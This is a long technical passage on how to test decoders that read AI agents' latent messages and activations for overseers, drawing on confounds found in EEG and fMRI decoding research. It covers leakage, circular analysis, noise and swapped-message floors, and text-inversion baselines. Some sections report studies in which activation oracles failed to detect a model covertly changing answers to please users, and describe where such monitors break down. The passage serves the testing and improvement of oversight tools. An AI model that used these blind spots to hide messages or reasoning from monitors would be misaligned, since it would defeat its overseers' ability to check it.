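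In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues tried to make decoding as easy as possible with photographs in random order. Over ten sessions, they showed one man 40,000 photographs, with a pause after each. The best of eight methods reached 7.0%, and the network that had scored 48.8% in the reply scored 2.5%. Their runs lasted 20 minutes, so the complaint about long sessions could apply here too. But all 100 runs showed a clear brain response when the pictures appeared, which suggests that the man was looking at them. EEG seems to carry a little information about an object's class, but none of these random-order experiments came close to the original claim.

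### Splitting messages by group

Anything that several latent messages share can give away the label, as the block did in the electrode recordings. Suppose a tester saves 40 messages from each episode, all with the same label, and splits them at random between training and test sets. A decoder can then recognize the episode from its topic or wording and repeat the label it learned. Splitting by group prevents this by keeping all of an episode's messages, paraphrases and twins on the same side of the split.

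Twins in particular make a random split meaningless. In the locker example, three of an episode's four versions might be in the training set and the fourth in the test set. A decoder that identifies the episode but doesn't read the code from the message will then always be wrong if it repeats a code it has seen for that episode, and always right if it has learned to name the missing one.

How wide the groups should be depends partly on which kind of overlap between training and test data inflates scores most. *CoupleFlow* (2026) examined EEG decoders that identify which of two voices a listener is attending to. Accuracy rose by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points when training and test excerpts came from the same trials. It rose by at most 2.0 points when the trials were kept apart but the same stories appeared in both sets. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (Kilgallen,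 Pearlmutter and Siskind, 2025) found a larger effect of shared content in other EEG studies, where reusing stimuli overstated accuracy by 4.46 to 7.42%. Shared content could matter still more for latent messages, because a key-value cache is computed directly from a text, while an EEG recording contains only faint traces of what a person saw or heard.

The right split also depends on what the developer wants to claim. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, tested one simple decoder three ways on recordings of 15 people imagining five phrases, where chance is 20%. It scored 32.7% with each person's trials split at random, 31.5% on an unseen stretch of the same person's recording, and 20.6% on an unseen person. The first two results support a claim about people the decoder has trained on, but the third doesn't support using it on anyone new.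 A tester of latent messages can hold out episodes, then whole prompt templates, then a whole sender model, and report each score next to the claim it supports.

Leakage often shows up as a sharp drop in the score when the tester switches from a random split to a grouped one. The decoder's errors can also reveal leakage. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a decoder that confused letters next to each other in the alphabet, such as f and g, more than letters with similar shapes. If the researchers recorded the letters in alphabetical order, the decoder was probably picking up the time of recording. A decoder that confuses messages generated one after another may have the same problem.

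Later users can contaminate a dataset even if it was well designed. Li and colleagues reviewed 122 papers that classified EEG data. About a third looked sound, about a third seemed contaminated, and the rest gave too little detail to judge. In about a dozen cases, the people who collected the data had designed the experiment carefully, but later users reintroduced the contamination. Anyone who publishes test messages should therefore publish the group labels and the split with them. Adeika and Osuagwu's code stops the run if a trial appears in more than one set or if the person held out for testing appears in the training data.

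### Choosing settings on the test data

Even a perfect split fails if the tester uses the test scores to make decisions. A decoder has many settings, including the layer, the token position, the wording of the question and the threshold at which a probe's output counts as a yes. Suppose a tester tries a probe on each of 32 layers of a model whose activations contain nothing relevant. If the 32 tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is

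$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 81\%$$

Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so tests on them are not independent. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore lower than it would be for independent tests, though usually still far above 5%. Guessing can also produce a respectable best score. On 40 yes-or-no questions, the best of 32 independent probes that only guess will score about 66% on average.

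Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, use the term "double dipping" for the mistake of selecting what to analyse and then analysing it with the same data. They applied common brain-imaging analyses to pure noise and found apparent effects. A simulation published by the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, shows how this happens. It selects the brain region that responds more strongly to condition A than to condition D, then uses the same data to compare A with B in that region. The true responses to A and B are equal, but the comparison comes out significant at p < 0.01 because selecting places with a high response to A also selects places where noise happened to raise that response. Using independent data for the selection removes the distortion.

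Discarding data can also make an analysis circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists removing "outliers" and dividing data into subgroups as forms of circular analysis when the reason for doing so is related to the result. A tester who sees the decoder fail on long messages and then excludes those messages as faulty has made this mistake.

Nested cross-validation keeps the choosing apart from the scoring. In the locker example, the tester can deal the 48 base episodes into four sets of 12, with one episode from each combination of setting and length in every set, and seal one set away. The other three sets are for development:

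1. Hold out one of the three sets.
2. Use the other two to choose a layer, by training on one and scoring on the other, then swapping them.
3. Retrain at the chosen layer on both sets, and score the decoder once on the set held out in step 1.
4. Repeat with each of the three sets held out in turn, and average the scores.

It doesn't matter if the three rounds choose different layers, because the average score describes the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a decoder. The tester then fixes every setting, trains a final decoder on all three sets, tests it on the sealed set and reports the score, whatever it is. If the developer changes the decoder after seeing that score, the sealed set has become development data, and the next version needs a new sealed set.

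A tester who wants a result for every layer, not just the best one, needs a stricter threshold. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives about 0.16% for 32 layers. Adeika and Osuagwu trained decoders on one person and tested them on another for 482 ordered pairs of people. About 24 pairs would be expected to pass at the uncorrected 5% level by chance, and no pair passed after correction.

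### Small tests and repeated messages

Combrisson and Jerbi named the trouble with short tests in the title of a 2015 paper, *Exceeding chance level by chance*. A decoder that guesses between two answers will average 50% over many tests, but it will often do better than that on any one of them. On 40 questions, the chance that it gets at least 26 right is

$$\sum_{k=26}^{40} \binom{40}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 4.0\%$$

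while the chance of at least 25 is 7.7%. So the decoder needs 26 right answers, or 65%, to beat chance at the usual 5% level. With 400 questions, about 54% would be enough.

Passing such a short test is only weak evidence that the decoder is good. A score of 26 out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 78%. Failing is also weak evidence that the decoder is bad, because a decoder with a true accuracy of 60% would reach 26 only about one time in three.

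Collecting more messages from the same few episodes helps less than it seems to. Treating related measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, and suspected it in another 36% that gave too little information to be sure.

The design-effect formula estimates how many independent messages a set is worth:

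$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of messages, $m$ is the number per episode, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the decoder's results on messages from the same episode. If $\rho$ is 0, the results are independent. If it is 1, the decoder gets each episode either entirely right or entirely wrong. For 2,000 messages from 50 episodes with a correlation of 0.2,

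$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2000}{1 + 39 \times 0.2} \approx 227$$

If the decoder scores 65%, the margin of error is then about 6 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 for 2,000 independent messages. More messages from the same episodes will hardly narrow it, because with this correlation 50 episodes can never provide as much information as more than 250 independent messages. Spreading the same 2,000 messages over 100 episodes would make them equivalent to about 417 independent messages. When the budget is limited, the tester should write more episodes instead of sampling more messages from each.

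### A permutation test, step by step

The binomial calculation assumes independent answers and a known chance level, but a real test may have neither. A permutation test instead estimates from the data how well the decoder would do if the labels were unrelated to the messages.

1. Run the full procedure with the true labels, including the grouped split and any choice of layer, and record the score.
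2. Shuffle the labels by group, as described below.
3. Run the full procedure again on the shuffled labels, retraining the decoder and choosing the layer afresh, and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffled scores that equal or beat the true one. With $b$ such scores out of $B$ shuffles, the p-value is $(b + 1)/(B + 1)$.

The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. Adeika and Osuagwu shuffled 200 times for most of their results, so their lowest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. For a neural network that took longer to retrain, they shuffled 50 times, which raised the minimum to about 0.02.

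How to shuffle the labels depends on how they are arranged. If all 40 messages from an episode share a label, the tester should shuffle labels between whole episodes. Shuffling them message by message would treat 2,000 related messages as independent. The shuffled scores would then cluster too tightly around chance, and a lucky score would look significant. If the labels differ within an episode, as they do between twins, the tester should shuffle them within each episode so that every topic keeps the same mix of labels.

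In the EEG dispute, shuffling the labels of single recordings would have made an accuracy of 82.9% look highly significant. But each person saw only one block per class, so shuffling labels between that person's blocks only renames the classes. A decoder that identifies blocks would score just as well after that shuffle, so the test would find no evidence that it had decoded the pictures.

Neighbouring rounds of a conversation resemble each other, so messages from successive rounds need different treatment. The tester can shift the whole row of labels by a random number of places, moving those that fall off the end back to the start. *Eccentricity Confound in EEG-based Visual Attention Decoding* (2026) shifts sequences of video segments in this way, which breaks their link with the EEG while preserving the structure within each.

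Shuffling by group also shows when there are too few groups. With six episodes, three for each of two labels, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect decoder could not get a p-value below 0.05, however many messages each episode contained.

A significant result shows that the score depends on the labels, but the cause may still be a confound, which is something that varies with the labels but isn't the content itself. Adeika and Osuagwu trained a decoder to distinguish imagined speech from rest. It scored 61.0%, while 95% of the runs with shuffled labels scored below 51.3%. They then applied it to the two seconds before the imagining began, when participants had just seen and heard the prompt and were preparing to imagine saying it. The decoder labelled this period as imagined speech as often as it did the imagined speech itself. It had evidently detected some after-effect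 of the prompt. Repeating the permutation test would not have revealed this, because the after-effect was present in every period of imagined speech and absent from every rest period.

### What a probe can learn from arbitrary labels

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed through its own ability to learn, even if the model does not represent the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring that ability directly in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

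Take a probe that labels each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. A vector that merely identifies the word "walk" is enough for the probe to learn that "walk" is usually a verb. The probe has then built a small dictionary, and its score says little about whether the model represents grammar. To make a control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and relabels the whole text to match, so that "walk" gets the same arbitrary label wherever it occurs. A new probe of the same kind then trains on these labels. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

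$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy on this task. This is a reason to use the simplest probe that is accurate enough.

The arbitrary labels should depend on whatever shortcut the tester is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict from a hidden state whether transplanting that state into another run would succeed. States from early in a model's reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control,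 so they were using more than position. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues say it leaves open whether the probe used the property or something irrelevant. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that used a language model's own prompting ability. The probe scored 74.48% on random word labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, yet the study's other evidence suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe, because the model's vectors may make such labels easy to learn. Many decoders of latent messages also contain a language model, so low selectivity should prompt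 further tests before anyone rejects the decoder.

Suppose a decoder is meant to report from latent messages whether the sender considers a supplier unreliable, and the same 30 supplier names recur throughout the episodes. The tester can label each name reliable or unreliable at random and train a second decoder on those labels. If the original scores 91% and the second scores 88%, the original may have learned little more than a list of names. The tester can then split the episodes by supplier, so that the test set contains only names absent from training. The second decoder cannot learn random labels for names it has never seen, so its score should fall to chance. If the score on the real labels stays high, memorised names cannot explain it.

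## Checking that the reading depends on the message

A decoder can perform well on episodes outside its training data while using very little of the message. Most decoders that produce sentences or pictures have two parts. A translator converts the signal into an intermediate representation, and a generator, pretrained on large amounts of text or images, turns that representation into the output. If the translator passes on only that an episode concerns a pump room, the generator can still produce a complete sentence about a failed pump, with a day and a cause, because text about pump rooms often contains such details.

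To find out how much of a score comes from the message, the tester runs the same decoder, with the same questions and settings, on an input unrelated to the right answer. The score on that input is the floor. Research on turning EEG into text shows the risk of not measuring it.

### Sentences from noise

In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo, Yang and colleagues re-examined a design that other researchers had published in 2022. Volunteers read sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia while electrodes recorded their EEG and a tracker followed their eyes. For each word a reader looked at, the system took 840 numbers summarising the EEG at that moment. A small network converted these into inputs for BART, a language model that then wrote the sentence. No sentence appeared in both the training and test sets.

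The researchers trained the system once on EEG and once on random numbers, and tested each version on both. The scores below are BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Writing freely | Given the correct previous words |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.87 | 39.34 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 |
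| Noise | Noise | 14.22 | 39.69 |

The version that used no EEG scored slightly higher than the one that used EEG throughout. When the system wrote freely, its output was unrelated to the text. For a review that called a film neither particularly good nor monstrous, the EEG version wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The noise version also began with "He was" and described someone's university degree.

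The right-hand column shows why such systems had seemed to work. Earlier studies had used teacher forcing during evaluation. At each step, they gave the language model the correct previous words of the target sentence instead of the words it had written. This is a normal way to train a language model, but in a test it supplies most of the answer. It roughly tripled BART's score whether the input was EEG or noise. For the film review, EEG and noise inputs produced exactly the same words under teacher forcing, and several of those words were correct.

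Scoring how well a decoder predicts each word of the sender's log when given the words before it would repeat this mistake. The decoder should instead write the whole reading, continuing from its own earlier words rather than the log's.

Jo and colleagues also tried two other language models, and one of them, T5, did slightly better with EEG. It scored 16.64 when trained and tested on EEG, compared with 15.42 to 15.95 in the other three conditions, and training and testing on EEG also came out ahead on a second combination of recordings. If the effect is real, it amounts to about one extra correct word in a hundred.

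Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, compared eight models on the same kind of data and again could not distinguish results with EEG from results with noise. They attributed much of this to the data, because EEG varies from hour to hour and each volunteer had read each sentence only once. So they recorded a new dataset, COFETT, in which two people silently recalled Chinese sentences over eight days, repeating some of them 16 times. They also had each model predict a vector from the EEG instead of writing text, and scored the vector by its correlation with a language model's vector for the sentence. The correlations were 9.1 to 17.1% with EEG and 1.4 to 6.5% with noise.

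The result is much narrower than the researchers suggest when they present it as evidence that EEG-to-text is feasible. In their analysis of how performance grows with data, the test recordings were the last two repetitions of sentences that also appeared in the training recordings, so a model could succeed by recognising a familiar sentence. When the researchers replaced the repetitions with new sentences, every model's correlation fell to within one point of its noise score. Even with repetitions, the models' text was hardly better than noise. The best performer on the new measure had a BLEU-1 score of 16.23 with EEG and 16.04 without.

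For all eight models, the noise correlation reported for COFETT matches the one reported for the older, English dataset to two decimal places. This would be very unlikely if the Chinese and English sentences had been tested separately. If the researchers reused the noise scores from the older dataset, the gap between EEG and noise on COFETT is not a proper comparison, because the noise baseline has to come from the same test items as the EEG score.

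### Pictures from shuffled brain data

Image generators can hide a weak signal even better than language models, because a sharp, realistic picture looks like evidence in itself. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined two systems that use fMRI to reconstruct what a person is looking at. fMRI measures blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Both systems predict features of the picture and of a written caption, then pass them to a text-to-image model.

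Both systems were developed on the Natural Scenes Dataset, where the better one captured most of the layout and subject of the test pictures. The researchers then tried the systems on Deeprecon, a dataset designed to keep the test categories out of the training set. The systems still drew realistic pictures, but often of the wrong thing, even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape. An older method that used no captions gave faithful results on both datasets, so the Deeprecon recordings did contain usable information.

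The difference came from the pictures. The Natural Scenes Dataset has around 30,000 recordings per person, but its captions form only about 40 clusters, most of which can be described in one word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The test pictures came from the same clusters as the training pictures. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole cluster from training, the features predicted for its pictures usually fell in a different cluster. For many clusters, the system never identified the right one.

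They call the cause output dimension collapse. If the translator is a linear regression, the features it predicts are always a weighted sum of the features it was trained on:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i m_i \, y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the feature vector of training picture $i$, and the new brain recording can change only the weights $m_i$. If the training pictures form a few clusters, almost any recording, including a meaningless one, produces features near those clusters, and the generator turns them into a typical giraffe or tennis match. In simulations, adding more examples from the same clusters didn't help, but adding new clusters did. A decoder of latent messages trained on 40 kinds of incident could have the same limitation, sorting each message into one of the 40 and leaving its language model to write the details.

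A common way of scoring these systems can miss this. Pairwise identification asks whether a reconstruction is closer to the correct picture than to another picture from the test set, so guessing scores 50%. Suppose the test pictures are spread evenly over $k$ categories, and a system always gets the category right but captures nothing else. It wins every comparison between categories and half of those within a category:

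$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{k} \times 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

That is 75% for two categories and 95% for ten. Testing whether a reading fits its own message better than a message on another topic will give similarly inflated results.

For each test picture, one of the original studies generated five images and presented the one most similar to that picture. Shirakawa and colleagues tested the effect of this selection alone by shuffling each voxel's values across the test recordings, which destroyed any link between the recordings and the pictures. The system still produced convincing images when they kept the best of five.

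The effect is easy to calculate for the parcel locker with four possible codes. A decoder that guesses is right 25% of the time. If the tester takes five guesses and keeps the best, at least one is right

$$1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$$

of the time. Testers should therefore fix the number of samples and the rule for choosing among them in advance, and the rule must not use the right answer. Whatever the rule is, it has to apply to the floor as well.

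A poor result could also be caused by the generator. The recovery check tests for this by leaving out the brain data and giving the generator the true features of the correct picture, as a perfect translator would. The older method then came close to reproducing the originals, but the two caption-based systems drew pictures that had the right subject and did not look much like the originals, so better brain reading could not have made them accurate. If a decoder of latent messages has separate parts, a tester can run the same check by computing the intermediate representation from the sender's log. If the decoder still writes the wrong pump number, the fault is in the part that writes the text.

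### What to use in place of the message

A tester can remove the message, or replace it with noise or a real message from another episode. The question, answer options, and correct answer still come from the original episode.

Testing a decoder on an empty message, made by deleting the vectors or setting them to zero, shows what it outputs from its prior and whether it does just as well with nothing to read. However, a decoder that never received an empty message in training may produce nonsense and score lower than it could by guessing sensibly. This baseline would then be too low, making the decoder look better than it is. Some decoders can't take zeros. The Activation Oracle formula, for example, divides each vector by its length, so the tester would have to skip that step and leave the oracle's own vectors unchanged.

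Replacing the message with noise tests whether the decoder needs a meaningful input or just any input. The random vectors should match the real ones in number, average and spread. Matching the number preserves any clue in the message's length, as in the test by Jo and colleagues, who used noise of the same length as the EEG. But noise lacks the structure of real activations, which can also make a decoder fail. Shirakawa and colleagues' shuffled recordings partly solve this problem because every voxel keeps realistic values, although the combinations never occurred in a real brain.

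An other-example message is one that the same sender really produced, but for a different test case. It has the usual format, numerical range and quirks of that sender, so the decoder has no reason to malfunction. It differs from the right message only in belonging to another episode. If the score drops, the decoder must have been using something specific to the episode. This makes it the fairest of the three controls. (Making the same swap at the receiver tests a different claim, that the receiver uses the message.)

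The tester should pair episodes at random and not insist that their answers differ. Suppose a decoder correctly reads the locker code from 40% of messages and guesses the rest of the time. Its score is

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 55\%$$

The decoder scores 25% with randomly paired messages, as it should, because those messages have no connection to the episode's code. If the tester allows only partners with a different code, the decoder reads the partner's code, which is wrong for the episode, 40% of the time and scores 15%. The floor would then be below chance because the decoder can read the messages, and its improvement over the floor would look larger than it is.

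The similarity of the two episodes also matters. In their review of imagined pictures, Zhang and colleagues recommend using one control recording from any other trial and another from the same category. A decoder that detects only the category will lose accuracy in the first comparison but not in the second. For latent messages, the equivalent of the stricter, same-category control is to swap messages between twins, which share everything except the planted fact.

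The readings of swapped messages are also worth scoring against the episodes the messages came from. If the readings depend on the message, they should be about as accurate by this measure as the readings of unswapped messages. If they match neither the original episode nor the one the message was swapped into, the swap may have disrupted the decoder, for example because the question mentions a harbour and the message concerns a clinic.

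Finally, a tester who has the resources should train a second decoder with the messages removed. This decoder learns to guess as well as it can from the question and the training answers, as Jo and colleagues' noise-trained models did. If the controls give different scores, the tester should use the highest as the floor, because the decoder could have reached that score without the right message.

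### Gain over the floor

The floor makes it possible to say how much of the available improvement the message provided:

$$\text{gain over the floor} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{floor}}$$

A gain of 0 means the decoder does no better with the right message than without it, and a gain of 1 means it is always right. A negative gain means it does worse than the control.

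Wang and colleagues provide the numbers for an example. Besides agent messages, they tested their Calibrated Latent Reader on models that solve arithmetic word problems in six steps of hidden vectors instead of written working. The reader receives the vectors but not the problem, and has to pick the model's final answer from four numbers. Random guessing would get 25% right. A question-only version, with zeros in place of the vectors, got 35.9%, and the full reader got 76.1% on a model based on GPT-2. The gain is therefore

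$$\frac{76.1 - 35.9}{100 - 35.9} = \frac{40.2}{64.1} \approx 63\%$$

Measured from chance instead of the floor, it would be 68%. That would credit the vectors with 10.9 percentage points that the reader can get from the answer options. By the same measure, even the question-only version would seem to cover 15% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, despite having nothing to read.

Differences in the question-only score can also put results in the wrong order. A small neural-network probe scored slightly higher on a model based on LLaMA (58.9%) than on the GPT-2 model (58.6%). Given LLaMA's question-only score of 39.1%, however, the probe's gain was lower on LLaMA, at about 33% compared with 35% on GPT-2.

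The floor was above chance because some answer options were more plausible than others. The wrong options came from the model's other attempts at the problem, the reference answer and other problems. For another question, whether a given number appears in the reference solution, Wang and colleagues drew the wrong numbers to match the distribution of the right ones. The question-only version then scored 49.8%, against 50% for guessing. Matching the options this way is better than correcting for a high floor afterwards, because it leaves more room to measure what the message contributes.

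Zhang and colleagues propose a related measure for reconstructions from brain activity, which they call neural dependence. Let $S$ be the average score with the right recordings, $S_{\text{null}}$ the score with recordings from other trials, and $S_{\text{chance}}$ the score expected from guessing. The measure and its normalised form are

$$\Lambda = S - S_{\text{null}}, \qquad \tilde{\Lambda} = \frac{S - S_{\text{null}}}{S - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

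The normalised form is the share of the above-chance score that depends on having the right recording. For the reasoning example, with the question-only score as $S_{\text{null}}$, it is 40.2/51.1, or about 79%. The gain for the same example is lower, at 63%, because it has a different denominator. A decoder that scores 30% on four-option questions, with a floor of 25%, gets all of its above-chance score from the message, so its normalised dependence is 100%. Its gain is only 7%, because it scores just five points above the floor. Reporting the score, floor and chance level lets readers calculate both measures.

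Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as a diagnostic that has unknown sensitivity and specificity and still needs validation on independent data. They add that even a positive result with recordings from the same category doesn't show that the details in a picture are right. Of the ten mental imagery studies they checked, one reported a control of this kind in a fully checkable form and five did so partially.

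Even a very good decoder may not get a perfect score on free text, because many sentences can express the same meaning. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, a study of people listening to stories in an fMRI scanner. Their decoder uses a language model to propose next words. A second model, trained on the listener's recordings, predicts the brain activity that each proposal would produce, and the decoder keeps the proposals whose predicted activity best fits the actual recording.

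Unlike the earlier EEG studies, theirs measured what the language model could do alone. The researchers generated 200 texts without brain data and scored them against the story in the same way as the decoder's text. For a realistic upper limit, they had the story translated into Mandarin and then machine-translated it back into English. The brain data clearly helped, but on a measure of similarity in meaning, the decoder's score was only about a fifth of the way from that of the texts generated without brain data to that of the translation.

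Their baseline corresponds to an empty message. A stricter baseline would use recordings of the same person listening to a different story, because any recording from that person might steer the decoder towards the kind of language common in its training stories.

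## Ruling out answers the overseer could have had without the decoder

A decoder can pass every test with removed and swapped messages and still give the overseer no new information. It may only have recovered the sender's log from the vectors, which is called text inversion, and an overseer who has the log could have read it directly.

The decoder may also have answered from its own general knowledge or relied on a confound such as message length. Each of these explanations needs its own baseline.

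### Answering from the text

The most direct check is to give a language model the sender's text and ask it the questions the decoder was asked. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* applied this check to six sets of questions that earlier studies had used to show that decoders work. Each item pairs a short text with a question about something it mentions, such as the currency of a country or the company behind a product. A LatentQA decoder received the activations of every token at one layer, and Patchscopes received the activation of a single token. The baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model that received only the text.

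With Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA reader and the text-only baseline both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, LatentQA 0.61, and Patchscopes 0.27. The Patchscopes figure is unstable, since its Llama average rose to 0.49 when the researchers ran their released code one job at a time instead of in parallel. That is still well below the baseline, even though Patchscopes got 32 attempts at each question and needed only one to contain the answer.

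Despite the tie, the LatentQA reader must have used the activations, because it never saw the text and could only have learned from them what each question was about. But these questions cannot distinguish a reader that reports what the target model has worked out from one that recovers the words "United States" and supplies "dollar" itself.

The researchers then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for this to happen. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations at layer 15. With the activations of all the tokens, the rebuilt texts matched the originals almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which compares short runs of words. With only one activation, the best score was 13. The rebuilt text tended to keep the form of a sentence but lose the details. For example, a team's 2005 move to Pizza Hut Park became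 a 2005 move to the Emirates Stadium.

An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt texts. It again averaged 0.64 when the texts were rebuilt from all the activations, but only about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes, when they were rebuilt from one. Decoding a whole key-value cache is closer to using all the activations, so anyone testing such a decoder should expect text inversion to work well.

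The text-only baseline should be as strong as the tester can make it. In this study, an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which penalised the untuned model for its wordiness. It might have beaten the LatentQA reader if it had been allowed more tokens or told to be brief.

### When the decoder and the sender know different things

A decoder that recovers the text can tell what a question is about, but it may still have to get the answer from somewhere else. To find out where, the researchers taught a target model facts that the decoder's model did not know, by fine-tuning the target on biographies of invented people. Each person had a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The decoder then had to report these attributes from the target's activations on texts that did not state them.

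The biographies came in three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the name, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version uses invented names and attributes, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays Zephyrball. Two further experiments used a larger set of fantasy people with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and fine-tuned the reader's model on their biographies too. These are the average scores over the six attributes:

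| Target model had learned | Reader's model had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | None | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled biographies | None | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy biographies | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Larger fantasy set | Larger fantasy set | Not reported | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| None | Larger fantasy set | Not reported | 0.37 | 0.27 |

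The first experiment alone would have looked impressive, because the LatentQA reader named the right country 72% of the time, twice as often as the text-only baseline. After the facts were shuffled, it named the right country 3% of the time. Even with activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the readers gave answers that fitted the original biographies better than the shuffled ones, because they were guessing from the names.

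The bottom row is the most damaging because the target had never seen the fantasy biographies, so a faithful reader should have found nothing to report. Both readers instead scored slightly higher than they had with a target that knew the facts. Guessing among ten or fewer answers accounts for some of their scores.

The zeros in the third row are weaker evidence against the readers, because a model can know a fact without representing it clearly every time it processes a name. On the larger set, a linear probe trained on the informed target's activations averaged only 0.25. The facts may have been faint or absent in the activations, in which case no reader could have done well.

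The researchers suggest that future tests use questions the two models answer differently, which is a good approach for latent messages. For example, a tester can train the sender to believe that a depot's locker opens with MIRAT, and the decoder to believe that it opens with KELVO. If the decoder answers "MIRAT" with the sender's message and "KELVO" without it, it has reported the sender's belief over its own.

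Building the decoder from a different model family would not solve the problem, since models from different families share most of their general knowledge. It may also stop the decoder from working. When the researchers trained a Ministral-based LatentQA reader on Llama's activations, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six original question sets, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 for a Llama-based reader. Its answers remained fluent, but given activations from a text about paella, it named Japan as the dish's country of origin. The researchers acknowledge that better training might help, but a developer who offers one decoder for several sender families should have to show results for each.

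### Tasks where nearby text does not help

Activation Oracles are obvious candidates for text inversion, because much of their training consists of predicting the tokens around an activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, also presented at ICML in 2026, describes three tasks for the publicly released Qwen3 oracles in which recovering text should not help:

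- The target model gets an arithmetic problem, and the oracle has to predict its answer before the model has written any of it. The oracle gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
- The target switches its answer to suit the user and then writes a justification that never mentions the user. The oracle could not reliably distinguish this from reasoning that the user had not influenced.
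- The target gets a logic puzzle with a key fact missing. The oracle could not identify what the model was confused about.

On all three tasks, the oracles performed at or near chance. They did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, but when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords close to the activations they were reading. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles' answers came mostly from their own pretraining. The oracles succeeded on some tasks closer to their training, such as detecting slight steering of a model before the effect showed in its text.

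*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that part of this failure came from the scoring. The Qwen3 oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question, so their accuracy stays near 50% even when they give "Yes" a higher probability in the right cases. A better measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On a task of detecting answers changed to please the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. But a default of "No" cannot explain the arithmetic result, because the oracle had to produce a number in that task.

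Bauer and colleagues also changed the training, and the largest improvement came from new questions. A language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first, so that text inversion would help the oracle less during training. They also used more text that the target had written itself, took activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and added them to the oracle at greater strength. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone contributed 0.066 of that increase. The oracle also became less vague and made fewer obviously false statements, but Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal. Oracles they trained for particular tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

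One of the benchmark's tests takes activations from identical tokens in different contexts. An oracle that recovers only those tokens will give the same answer each time. The new oracles improved considerably on this test, but an oracle can pass it by recovering a word from several sentences back, because an activation carries traces of all the text the model has read so far.

A stricter baseline is a second model trained like the oracle but given the full text up to that point and no activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and found that it performed similarly to the oracle, but they are too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. They say that if the result holds up, oracles could still show which activation contains a piece of information or help audit a different model, but oracles would be no more useful than text for monitoring.

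### Evidence that decoders read more than text

The best evidence for the decoders comes from facts that are in the target's weights but not in its input. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from an original model and applied them to fine-tuned copies, so the oracles could not have learned the new facts during training. In their own version of the test with shuffled biographies, the input was only "My name is" and a name. For the open-weight models, accuracy was about 5% with an untrained reader and about 14% with the full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%, although adding other kinds of training data made no clear difference there.

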